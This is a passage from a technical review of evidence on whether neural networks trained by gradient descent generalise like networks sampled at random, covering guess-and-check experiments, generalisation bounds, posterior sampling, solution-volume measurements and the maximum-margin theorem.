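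This conclusion depends heavily on binning the networks by loss. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues say that SGD would perform much better without the bins, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses. Suppose that networks with low loss score 95% and networks with high loss score 80% under either method. If 90% of SGD runs but only 10% of guesses end with a low loss, SGD averages 93.5% and guessing 81.5%, even though their accuracies are equal within each bin. Equal accuracy within bins would show that the normalised loss predicts accuracy equally well for both methods, but not that the optimiser contributes little, because its contribution may be to reach a low normalised loss.

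For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two other methods that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had reported a similar result for an image network called VGG13, which generalised far better than a linear model whether it was trained with any of eleven gradient methods or either of two non-gradient methods.

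These results are good evidence that an optimiser doesn't have to follow the exact gradient. But a search that repeatedly moves to nearby weights with a lower loss has its own basins of attraction, so it may not reach functions in proportion to their prior probability. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that the experiments on larger samples do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

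### The rescaling test

Peleg and Hein re-examined this work in their experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess and check almost matched SGD only when they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had. The better-chosen scale that raised SGD's accuracy to 96.3% came from Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that adjusts the scale of the weights in each layer.

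Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes neither the prior nor the posterior over functions, so any change in SGD's accuracy must come from training. This is strictly true only for networks without additive constants. According to Peleg and Hein's parameter counts, their full-size LeNet had 228 such constants among its 43,746 parameters, so the invariance may be only approximate. But the measured accuracy of guess and check hardly changed with rescaling, which suggests that the constants made little difference.

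Peleg and Hein argue that SGD resembled random sampling so closely in the earlier study because the large starting weights almost stopped SGD once it had fitted the images. They call the match within loss bins an artefact of this poor initialisation. With better initialisation, SGD reached such low normalised losses that there were hardly any randomly sampled networks to compare it with at the same loss.

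Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 epochs with a batch size of 2, which for 16 images comes to 480 steps. To check whether SGD gained its advantage only by training long after it had fitted the data, they also looked at networks after a single epoch, or eight steps. These networks had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks but were still more accurate, both on average and at equal loss.

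Another test used 500 networks found by guess and check as starting points for SGD. These networks already had zero training error, so any further change came from lowering the cross-entropy loss. Nearly all of them improved, and their mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. SGD therefore moved them from typical members of the posterior to a part of it that random draws seldom reach.

This is strong evidence against the claim that random sampling matches SGD on these tasks. A weaker version of the volume hypothesis is still viable, because a typical random network that fits 16 images is far more accurate than chance. Peleg and Hein also found that SGD did better for other pairs of digits and for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but always with small training sets. Later measurements suggest that SGD's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows.

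### Width, depth and the normalised loss

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guess and check becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, which they took as a sign that good solutions gain volume. Whether accuracy improves with width depends on how the loss is normalised.

For each image, their method amounts to dividing the difference between the two outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that passes on four signals unchanged has a norm of 2, and one that passes on 100 signals unchanged has a norm of 10. The method can therefore divide a wide network's outputs by a larger number than a narrow network's, even when the boundary between the classes is equally far from the images in both. If so, a wide network needs a boundary further from its training images to land in the same bin,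 and it may be more accurate for that reason.

Peleg and Hein instead divided the difference between the outputs by an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that this difference can change per unit of change in the image. Dividing by the true constant would give a lower limit on the distance from the image to the boundary. They could only estimate the constant from the network's slope at the training and test images, so their version is also an approximation. With this normalisation, the accuracy of guess and check within a fixed bin fell as the network widened, the opposite of the earlier result.

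Since two reasonable normalisations give opposite answers, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average accuracy without bins. They tested LeNets with 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST, along with fully connected networks and small ResNets, and repeated each comparison on four sets of training images. The accuracy of networks trained with SGD improved clearly with width. The accuracy of networks found by guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fits the data also stayed about the same. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from training.

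When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest networks on 400 images, these networks still fitted every image and predicted much better than after training on a smaller set. So weights that predict well exist for these networks, but SGD didn't find them when the training set was small.

Depth had a different effect. Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, then repeatedly removed the largest layer until one of each kind remained. Guess and check did consistently worse in the deeper networks, and SGD did either worse or no better. Because the two methods behaved similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

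They also found that deeper random networks were less likely to fit the training images, and they interpret this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. But deeper networks might also fit less often because they are more biased towards giving nearly every input the same label. Mingard and colleagues had proved that extra ReLU layers strengthen this bias at infinite width. A network with that bias would rarely fit eight images of each digit, even if its functions were simpler than those of a shallow network. We can't tell which explanation is right from the probability of fitting the data alone.

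### Why guessing can generalise

The formula for the number of guesses needed also explains why the networks that fit the data tend to predict well. Let p be the prior probability of the target function, the one that labels every input correctly. A network that computes the target fits any training set, so P(S) is at least p, however many examples there are. The product a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n can stay at or above p only if most of its factors are close to 1. A factor close to 1 means that nearly all the networks that fit the earlier examples also label the next one correctly, even though it was not used to select them.

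To turn this into a number, note that 1 − a is never more than ln(1/a). Adding up the fractions of networks that each example rejects gives

(1 − a_1) + (1 − a_2) + … + (1 − a_n) ≤ ln(1/P(S)) ≤ ln(1/p)

If the examples come independently from the same source, each one rejects a fraction of the networks that fit the earlier examples, and on average this fraction equals those networks' true risk. The average risk over the whole sequence is therefore at most ln(1/p)/n. If p = 2^−50, about one in 10^15, then ln(1/p) is 34.7, and with 1,000 examples the average risk is at most 3.5%. A uniform prior over the 2^1000 ways of labelling 1,000 inputs would not give this guarantee, because the target's share would be far too small.

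Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a bound for a single network that guess and check returns. If

n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

then the network has a true risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability covers both the choice of training set and the random draws. The theorem is about classification into two classes. It requires independent examples, labels without noise, and a prior that does not depend on the training data. It also requires ε to lie between 0 and 1, δ between 0 and 1/5, and p to be positive but below 1/2. In the example with p = 2^−50 and n = 1,000, the extra term raises the guaranteed risk from 3.5% to 4.6% at 95% confidence.

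Their proof treats guess and check as choosing from a short list of functions that does not depend on the training data. The target comes up after about 1/p draws on average, so the procedure usually stops by then. A function with risk above ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). If n is large enough, it is unlikely that any of the roughly 1/p functions drawn has risk above ε and still fits the data. In 2024, Berchenko used the same kind of argument for a "naive algorithm" equivalent to guess and check, in work on random trees that compute Boolean functions.

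A corollary proves the volume hypothesis for targets with enough prior probability. With a 6 in place of the 3 in the formula, networks with risk of ε or more make up less than δ of the posterior for at least a fraction 1 − δ of training sets. If p = 2^−50, n = 1,000 and ε = 10%, δ is about 0.00004. For nearly every training set, networks with risk below 10% then have more than 20,000 times the posterior probability of the rest.

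For 16 training images, the same p gives a bound above 200%, which is useless. Even without the extra term, the target would need a prior probability of more than 6% to bring the bound down to the 17% error that Peleg and Hein measured for guess and check. So the theorem shows that guessing can generalise, but it doesn't explain the accuracy in their experiments.

### How large the target's prior probability might be

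The argument now depends on p, which Buzaglo and colleagues estimate by assuming that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the target. A wider network, the student, computes the same function if some of its hidden units match the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those unused units can then take any value, so a simple function can have a large share of the prior even when every setting of the weights is equally likely.

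Suppose each weight takes one of four values, including zero, with equal probability. The student network has ten inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no additive constants, while the teacher needs only two hidden units. The student therefore has 1,100 weights. It copies the teacher if two of its units have the right 20 incoming weights and all 100 outgoing weights are correct, with 98 of them at zero. The other 980 weights can take any value. The target's prior probability p is therefore at least 4^−120, so ln(1/p) is at most about 166.

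If we leave out the extra term, about 1,660 examples are enough for an error of 10%. A standard bound that counts all 1,100 weights would require about 15,200. The first figure grows with width, because each extra hidden unit adds an outgoing weight that has to be zero. With 200 hidden units, it rises to about 3,050. This is only an upper limit on the number of examples needed. Peleg and Hein saw no loss of accuracy in wider guessed networks, although in some simplified models guess and check provably gets worse with width.

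For deeper fully connected networks, the same method gives a stronger result if each hidden unit has an additional weight that multiplies its input. Setting that one weight and the unit's additive constant to zero switches the unit off. With Q possible values for each weight, the bound is

ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × sum over layers of (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l)

where d*_l is the width of layer l in the teacher and d_l its width in the student. The number of examples depends mainly on the size of the teacher and grows only linearly with the width of the student. The proof requires the two networks to have the same depth and an activation function that maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

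Nobody knows whether such narrow teachers exist for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated what their bound would require on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To guarantee an error of at most 30% for ResNet18, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 parameters in total. It would also have to label every image correctly, which no network has managed even on MNIST. In their extension to imperfect teachers, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

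The proof also depends on limited numerical precision. With continuous weights, the chance of copying a teacher exactly is zero, so Buzaglo and colleagues instead assumed that the training inputs stay some distance from the teacher's boundaries, and proved a bound for two-layer networks under that assumption. On inputs from a standard Gaussian, however, the distances they measured were close to the limits of numerical precision, and the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

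*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) argues that the volume hypothesis is either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. The same weights can be a good solution for one target and a bad one for another with the same training labels, so the volume of good solutions depends on the target as well as on the network and the training set. The prior over functions, by contrast, is fully defined without a target. If this prior favours simple functions and the target is simple, it follows that good solutions occupy a large volume.

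### When some labels are wrong

Real training sets contain wrong labels, and a network with zero training error has to reproduce them. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) studied guess and check when a teacher supplies the labels and a fraction ε* of them are flipped at random.

When a fraction ε* of the labels is flipped, the target no longer fits the training set, so the probability P(S) that a random network fits it keeps falling as the number of examples n grows. Recording which labels are wrong takes about nH(ε*) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. Harel and colleagues constructed networks that store the flipped labels in close to this number of zero-or-one weights. If the student is not too wide for the size of the training set, P(S) is then at least about 2^(−nH(ε*)). With 10% of labels flipped, H(0.1) is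 0.47, so in a typical step at least 2^−0.47, or 72%, of the networks that fit the earlier examples also fit the new one. The error is therefore at most about 28%, measured against labels of which 10% are wrong.

That limit holds even if mistakes are more common for some inputs than for others. When the mistakes are independent of the input, Harel and colleagues proved that the expected error approaches 2ε*(1 − ε*), which is 18% for 10% noise. A network would have this error if it differed from the teacher on 10% of new inputs and the test labels differed from the teacher on an unrelated 10%, because the network and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Against correct labels, the network's error would be 10%. Memorising the mistakes therefore increases the error roughly in proportion to their number, without ruining the rest of the network's predictions. The smallest network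 that fits the data has the same limiting error.

The conditions are strict. The inputs and the main weights are all zero or one, each unit outputs zero or one, and the network has at least 16 layers. The number of examples, n, must be much larger than the square of the number of inputs, but small enough that the same input rarely appears with contradictory labels. The layers must also be wider than n^(3/4), which is about 32,000 units for a million examples. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that the required depth and width may be impractical for real datasets.

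## Measuring solution volumes where guessing is impossible

Guess and check can't find networks that fit 600 images in ten classes, because it would need about 10^600 draws if random networks labelled images by chance. A walk through weight space can find them, because it changes the weights a little at a time, so the network still fits most of the images it already fitted. Statisticians use such walks to sample from a posterior, and physicists use them to measure volumes. Both methods now work on neural networks that guessing can't find.

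### Sampling the posterior of a finite network

Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a long sequence of weight settings, each a modification of the one before. The modification rule ensures that, in the long run, the sequence visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The sequence may need to be very long to get close to these proportions. *Position* (2026) argues for using these methods more, but notes that common samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability, and that more sophisticated ones were slow in high dimensions and hard to configure.

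In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used a form of Langevin dynamics to sample the weights of two networks, a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a classifier of film reviews. They gave the weights momentum, estimated gradients from small batches, and shortened the steps towards the end of each cycle to reduce the error from moving in discrete jumps. They sampled at a range of temperatures, T, where T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

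At T = 1, the averaged predictions of the sampled networks were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. On CIFAR-10 they improved markedly when T was below 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 they were better than SGD's. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect. They found that several earlier groups had also used temperatures below 1, in two cases by accident. To check their sampler, they generated artificial data from the prior. On these data, T = 1 gave the best predictions, as theory requires, and the sampler's results closely matched those of a more exact one.

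*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used that more exact sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on similar networks. The sampler treats the weights as a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are the probable weights. It gives the particle a random push, lets it slide a long way, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 of Google's specialised processors.

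They found little sign of the cold posterior effect, and T = 1 was close to the best temperature. They attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), which they did not use in their main experiments. The loss on such copies does not correspond to a proper likelihood, so a "posterior" built from it is not the Bayesian one. Changing the scale or shape of the prior over weights made little difference to the predictions, and they concluded that the architecture does more than the weight distribution to determine the prior over functions.

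As in the comparisons with Gaussian processes, the predictions here are averaged over many posterior draws, and averaging helps on its own. If three networks are each right on 80% of images and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on 89.6%. These results are therefore not a direct comparison of SGD with posterior sampling. A fair comparison would use a deep ensemble, which averages many networks trained from different random starts.

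At T = 1, Wenzel and colleagues found that averaging the predicted probabilities of many networks sampled from the posterior gave a higher cross-entropy loss than a single network trained with SGD. The loss of averaged probabilities is never higher than the average loss of the individual networks, so the sampled networks must also do worse than the SGD network on average, by at least as much. But this applies to the distribution they sampled, which data augmentation may have distorted.

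Izmailov and colleagues did compare averages fairly, and the posterior average beat both deep ensembles and single trained networks. We can't infer from this how one draw compares with one SGD run, because an average also benefits when its members make different mistakes. A set of diverse but mediocre networks can beat a set of better ones that all fail on the same images. The deep ensembles' predictions also differed measurably from the posterior average's, by about as much as a standard Langevin sampler's did, so SGD does not exactly reproduce the finite-width posterior in these networks.

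Izmailov and colleagues' sampler moved more freely among functions than among weights. They compared separate walks using a standard diagnostic that is close to 1 when one walk covers the same range as several. The diagnostic was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For some weights it was very large, so the walks had settled in different parts of weight space while making much the same predictions.

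### How the Wang-Landau method works

Physicists introduced the Wang-Landau method in 2001. It estimates the density of states, g(A, Q), which is the volume of weight space where the network has training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At perfect training accuracy, the value of Q with the largest g is the test accuracy that a single network, drawn at random from those that fit the training data, would probably have.

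Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million networks have low test accuracy, a thousand have medium accuracy and one has high accuracy. A walk that treats all networks alike would spend nearly all its time among the million. If we weight each network by 1/g, where g is the number of networks at its level, every level has a total weight of 1 and the walk spends a third of its time at each. We don't know g in advance, so the method learns it during the walk:

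1. Set the estimate of g to 1 at every level, set a count of visits to zero, and choose a factor f, usually e ≈ 2.718.
2. Change a few weights at random and measure the accuracies (A′, Q′) of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise stay.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current level by f, and add one to that level's count.
5. When the counts are nearly equal, reset them to zero, replace f by its square root and continue.

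At first, the walk visits levels with many networks more often. Each visit to a level raises the estimate of its volume, which makes the next visit less likely. The walk visits all levels equally often only when the estimates are proportional to the true volumes. In the example, it would then accept one in a thousand proposed moves from the medium level to the low one, and every proposed move in the other direction.

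The large initial f lets the estimates grow quickly, since a thousand visits multiply a level's estimate by e^1000. It also leaves them rough, and the smaller values of f refine them. The final estimates share an unknown constant factor, so they give only ratios of volumes, but these are enough to find the peak. The test labels guide the walk only so that it explores rare levels long enough to measure them, and they don't affect the answer.

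An early application, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), used a small, fully connected network to separate two interleaved spirals of points. Among networks with zero training error, those with very high test accuracy took up the most volume, and the accuracy with the largest volume rose with depth.

### Small networks in which random solutions win

Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this work to more tasks and larger networks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026). For the spirals, they changed one weight at a time. For the other tasks, they used a version of the method from molecular simulation that treats the weights as atoms and moves them all at once. This version works only with quantities that vary smoothly, so they replaced the test accuracy with a smooth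 approximation that was within 1.5 percentage points of it after the early part of the run.

They measured volume uniformly, with every weight between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the network's width. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance that takes up the most volume (or, for the spirals, the average over the volume) with the average test performance of SGD runs when they reached that loss.

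| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical random network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals, two classes | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Better by a large margin |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 250 | 362 | Better, especially at low loss |
| Deer or frog, from CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| An electronic property of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

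On the digits, at a training loss of about 0.04, the typical random network had a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. Yang and colleagues checked this with an ordinary simulation of the network as a physical system at low temperature, and the test accuracy climbed slowly towards 76%. It kept climbing even when they looked only at moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041, so the improvement did not come only from a better fit. One would expect this if long, noisy motion gradually carries the weights into the larger region, which the SGD runs had not reached.

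The advantage of random networks shrank as the networks got wider. Yang and colleagues measured this most fully on a task of predicting a spiral pattern of numerical values from 250 examples, for which they trained networks with Adam because SGD did much worse. Random networks were clearly better at a width of 30, but the advantage was gone at a width of 1,000, where the network had about a million weights. On house prices it had almost disappeared at a width of 100, and on the polymers it was gone at 50. On the digits, it was largest with two channels per layer and about equal with three and four.

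Yang and colleagues connect this trend with the infinite-width limit, but in that limit theory guarantees that training matches the posterior only when just the last layer is trained. Another possible explanation is that SGD works poorly in very narrow networks. Peleg and Hein found that trained networks improved with width, while networks found by guessing stayed about the same. If that happened here too, the random networks' advantage would shrink simply because SGD improved.

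The comparison at equal training loss, like Chiang and colleagues' loss bins, leaves out whatever SGD contributes by reaching a low loss. That may matter here, because the typical random network's accuracy on the digits kept rising as the loss fell from about 0.4 to 0.02. Yang and colleagues also describe the limits on the weights as part of the sampling method. If the SGD runs had no such limits, they could have reached the same loss with larger weights and less well-placed boundaries between classes.

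### Binary networks with up to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues studied training sets between the tiny ones that allow guessing and larger ones. They used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, so the volume is the number of weight settings, out of the 2^N possible for N weights. Their base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper one had an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and tested on 10,000.

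Each proposed move flipped three to nine weights, and about 40% of these moves were accepted. To save time, four or six walkers explored overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours (almost four weeks) and nearly a billion steps per walker. The walkers covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a range about ten points wide around the peak. Trial runs located the peak, so the walkers might have missed a separate region that they could reach only by passing through worse networks.

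For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight and uses its sign when the network runs. They updated these numbers with Adam, using either the full training set or small batches at each step. For the base network on MNIST with 30 images, random solutions had a test accuracy of 28.5% and full-batch gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%. They conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes as the training set grows.

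Whether it does depends on how one measures the lead. A lead of 13.5 points over an accuracy of 75% removes more than half of the errors, while a lead of 30.2 points over 28.5% removes about two-fifths. The table gives full-batch gradient descent's lead in percentage points and the ratio of the random networks' errors to those of gradient descent.

| Data and network | Lead with 30 images | Lead with 300 | Lead with 600 | Error ratio with 30 | Error ratio with 300 | Error ratio with 600 |
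|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.17 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.56 |

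As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the lead of trained solutions over random ones, in percentage points, fell for every network. The error ratio fell on Fashion-MNIST but rose on MNIST, where random solutions ended up making about twice as many errors as trained ones. The fall on Fashion-MNIST is partly due to trained networks failing to improve with more images. Between 300 and 600 images, the average accuracy of the trained base network went from 76.5% to 76.4% and that of the deeper one fell from 72.8% to 71.0%, while random solutions improved by four or five points.

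Gradient descent's shrinking lead is still the right measure for explaining why networks generalise at all. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. With 30 MNIST images, the base network's random solutions scored 18.5 points above chance, or 38% of gradient descent's 48.7-point gain. With 600 images, they scored 65 points above chance, or 83% of gradient descent's 78.5-point gain. Random sampling therefore explains much more of the networks' ability to generalise with the larger training set. On MNIST, though, training did not become less important in explaining why trained networks make as few errors as they do.

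Gradient descent also makes better use of data. In all six cases, the network trained on 300 images was more accurate than the typical random solution for 600. Pakman and colleagues found that the test accuracies of random solutions cluster more tightly around the peak as the training set grows. Mingard and colleagues had similarly found that a few functions take up more of the posterior when there are more training examples. But random solutions can cluster around one accuracy while training reaches another.

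The experiment also gives some evidence about which part of training produces this advantage. Both versions of gradient descent beat random sampling in all 18 combinations of dataset, network and training size. Full-batch training had a higher average accuracy than small batches in 16 of them, and trailed by 1.4 and 0.2 points in the other two, well within the spread between runs. Batch noise therefore can't be the source of the advantage here, since the advantage was usually larger without it. However, both versions used Adam with a single learning rate, and results with small batches varied by as much as ten points from run to run, so better tuning might have changed which version did better. The comparison also can't show whether the advantage comes from following gradients in general or from the particular way Adam adjusts its steps.

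### Why the two studies disagree

Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflicting results about random sampling to the amount of data. They say Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD because they used very few images, and Yang and colleagues found none because they used many. The raw numbers don't support this explanation. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on digits, with 250 training images, random solutions beat SGD by about eight points. In Pakman and colleagues' experiment with 300 images, SGD with small batches beat the base network's random solutions by 11.7 points.

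The amount of data relative to the size of the network differs far more. Yang and colleagues had about 0.7 images per weight, and Pakman and colleagues about 0.004. A network with few weights to spare has less freedom to fit the images in ways that generalise badly, and may also be harder to train with SGD. But the experiments also differ in which networks they compare (those at equal training loss or all those with zero training error) and in the type of weights (continuous or binary). Varying the number of training images for a network of fixed size, as Pakman and colleagues did, cannot show which of these differences reversed the result.

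The evidence from binary networks also conflicts with guess and check on the effect of width. In five of the six comparisons, random solutions in the wider network were 0.8 to 2.4 points more accurate than those in the base network, and in the sixth they were 0.1 points less accurate. Peleg and Hein had seen little or no benefit from width. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of networks and data.

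### The volume around one trained network

The density of states covers all networks with a given accuracy. Two other studies instead measure the volume around a single trained network: *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, by Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025). Both include only the networks that can be reached from the trained one in a straight line without crossing a threshold. This leaves out distant copies of the same function, such as those made by swapping hidden units. The four studies therefore use different definitions of volume.

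| Study | Which networks the volume includes | How it weights them |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | All those with a given training loss and test performance | Uniformly, within limits on each weight |
| Pakman and colleagues | All those with a given training and test accuracy | Each binary network once |
| Scherlis and Belrose | Those around one trained network whose predictions are nearly the same | By the initialisation distribution |
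| Fan and colleagues | Those around one trained network whose training loss is low | Uniformly, without limits |

To measure a volume of this kind, one picks a random direction, moves away from the trained network until it crosses the threshold, and records the distance r. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^4300 times as much to this average. The directions with the largest r therefore dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose show that the estimate from randomly sampled directions is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small.

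They reduced this error by sampling more often along directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, which they found using information that Adam already stores during training. A correction for the uneven sampling keeps the estimate right on average. The estimate can easily be too low but is very unlikely to be far too high, so they treat a larger estimate as better. It is still unclear how close the estimate is to the true value.

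Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000 that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution would fall in the region around the trained model where its predictions hardly change. This number is not evidence that training is biased, because every small region has a tiny probability in a space with so many dimensions, and training has to end in one of them. Testing for bias would require comparing the region with those around other models that fit equally well, and knowing how many such regions there are.

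In a second experiment that came closer to this, Scherlis and Belrose used CIFAR-10 and an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the training data but generalised worse, and the volume around it ended up smaller. That volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it after about 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison images also diverged strongly. This supports the idea that bad solutions take up less volume, but the experiment compared only single regions. Bad solutions could still have a larger total volume if there were more regions of them.

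Scherlis and Belrose don't expect training to sample exactly from the posterior over weights. For example, suppose a bowl-shaped loss has curvature 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the starting weights have the same spread in both. After time t, gradient descent multiplies the spread in a direction of curvature h by e^(−ht). At t = 2, the spread in the shallow direction is about 400 times that in the steep one. In the posterior, ignoring the prior, it would be only twice as large. They therefore favour a weaker hypothesis, that training ends in each region with probability proportional to the region's prior probability but does not follow the posterior within it.

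They suggest testing this directly by measuring the volume of starting weights around a given initialisation that lead to the same final behaviour. This would estimate part of the basin of attraction, and comparing it with the volume around the trained network would show whether the two rise and fall together.

### How the volumes change with more data

Fan and colleagues asked why training on a small dataset never produces the excellent solutions that training on a large one does. Those solutions also fit the small dataset, since a network that fits 60,000 digits fits any 60 of them. On MNIST, a fully connected network reached a test accuracy of 97.7% when trained on all the training images and 67.5% when trained on 0.1% of them. Fan and colleagues trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured the volume of the low-loss region around each one, using only the small dataset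 to compute the loss. They set the edge of the region at a training loss of 0.1 and sampled 500 directions for each network.

The networks trained on few images had much larger volumes than those trained on many, although they predicted far worse. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was true at every size tested. When volume was measured by the loss on a given dataset, the network trained on only that dataset had a larger volume than networks trained on additional correct examples. Adding wrongly labelled examples reduced the volume even more. The researchers' explanation is that training tends to find large regions, and that the best solutions lie in smaller regions until more data shrink or remove the larger ones.

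The volumes shrank as the dataset grew. On image tasks, the largest distance to the edge followed a power law in the number of training examples, with exponents between about −0.09 and −0.37. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the exponent was −0.18, so a thousandfold increase in data reduced the distance to about 28% of its original length. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by about 55,000 orders of magnitude.

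Within one dataset, solutions in larger regions tended to generalise better. Fan and colleagues found larger volumes and modestly better accuracy when they trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. But across datasets, the best solutions were in the smaller regions. Common solutions have higher prior probability, but with only 60 images they need not be good. The results fit Pakman and colleagues' finding that random solutions are poor with 30 images and much better with 600.

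The measurements have errors that may matter. Fan and colleagues used the simple estimate, adjusted for the scale of the weights in each layer, rather than the improved sampling that Scherlis and Belrose had proposed. They argue that the differences between image networks are too large to be errors, and they saw the same trends with only 50 directions. That argument is weaker for two other tasks, separating points on a spiral-shaped surface and arithmetic with remainders after division by 97. On these tasks, networks trained on more data sometimes had larger volumes, and volumes differed about as much between random seeds as between datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions might together take up more volume than a few large ones, but their method cannot check this because it measures one region at a time.

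Fan and colleagues also tracked the volume during training on the arithmetic task. The network fitted its training examples early, but its test accuracy hardly moved for a long time and then rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed but the volume fell steadily. They interpret this as the network finding a large region first and a smaller, better one later. The fall in volume is hard to reconcile with the idea that training always drifts towards more volume once the network fits the data. One possible reason for it is that the optimiser, AdamW, also shrinks the weights. Their uniform measure of volume treats small and large weights equally, whereas a Gaussian prior gives a higher density to weights near zero. The region could therefore have lost volume by their measure without becoming less probable under the initialisation distribution.

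## Proofs that gradient descent can differ from random sampling

Experiments on images do not settle why training and random sampling give different results. In some simple models, one can calculate where gradient descent ends up, and in several of them this provably differs from what random sampling would give. Batch noise cannot cause these differences, because the proofs use full-batch gradient descent.

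### The maximum-margin theorem

With squared loss and Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent on a linear model can sample exactly from the posterior. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem that rules this out for a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Such a classifier labels an input x as 1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, and its loss on an example with correct label y is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)).

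The theorem covers data that some linear classifier labels perfectly. On such data the loss has no minimum, because lengthening a w that labels everything correctly always lowers the loss without changing any label. Gradient descent therefore lengthens w for ever, and only the direction of w affects the labels. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector for which y(ŵ·x) is at least 1 on every training example, and the remainder ρ(t) becomes negligible compared with ŵ ln t. The direction of w therefore approaches that of ŵ, whose boundary has the maximum margin, meaning it is as far as possible from the nearest training points. This happens from any starting weights and with any small enough learning rate.

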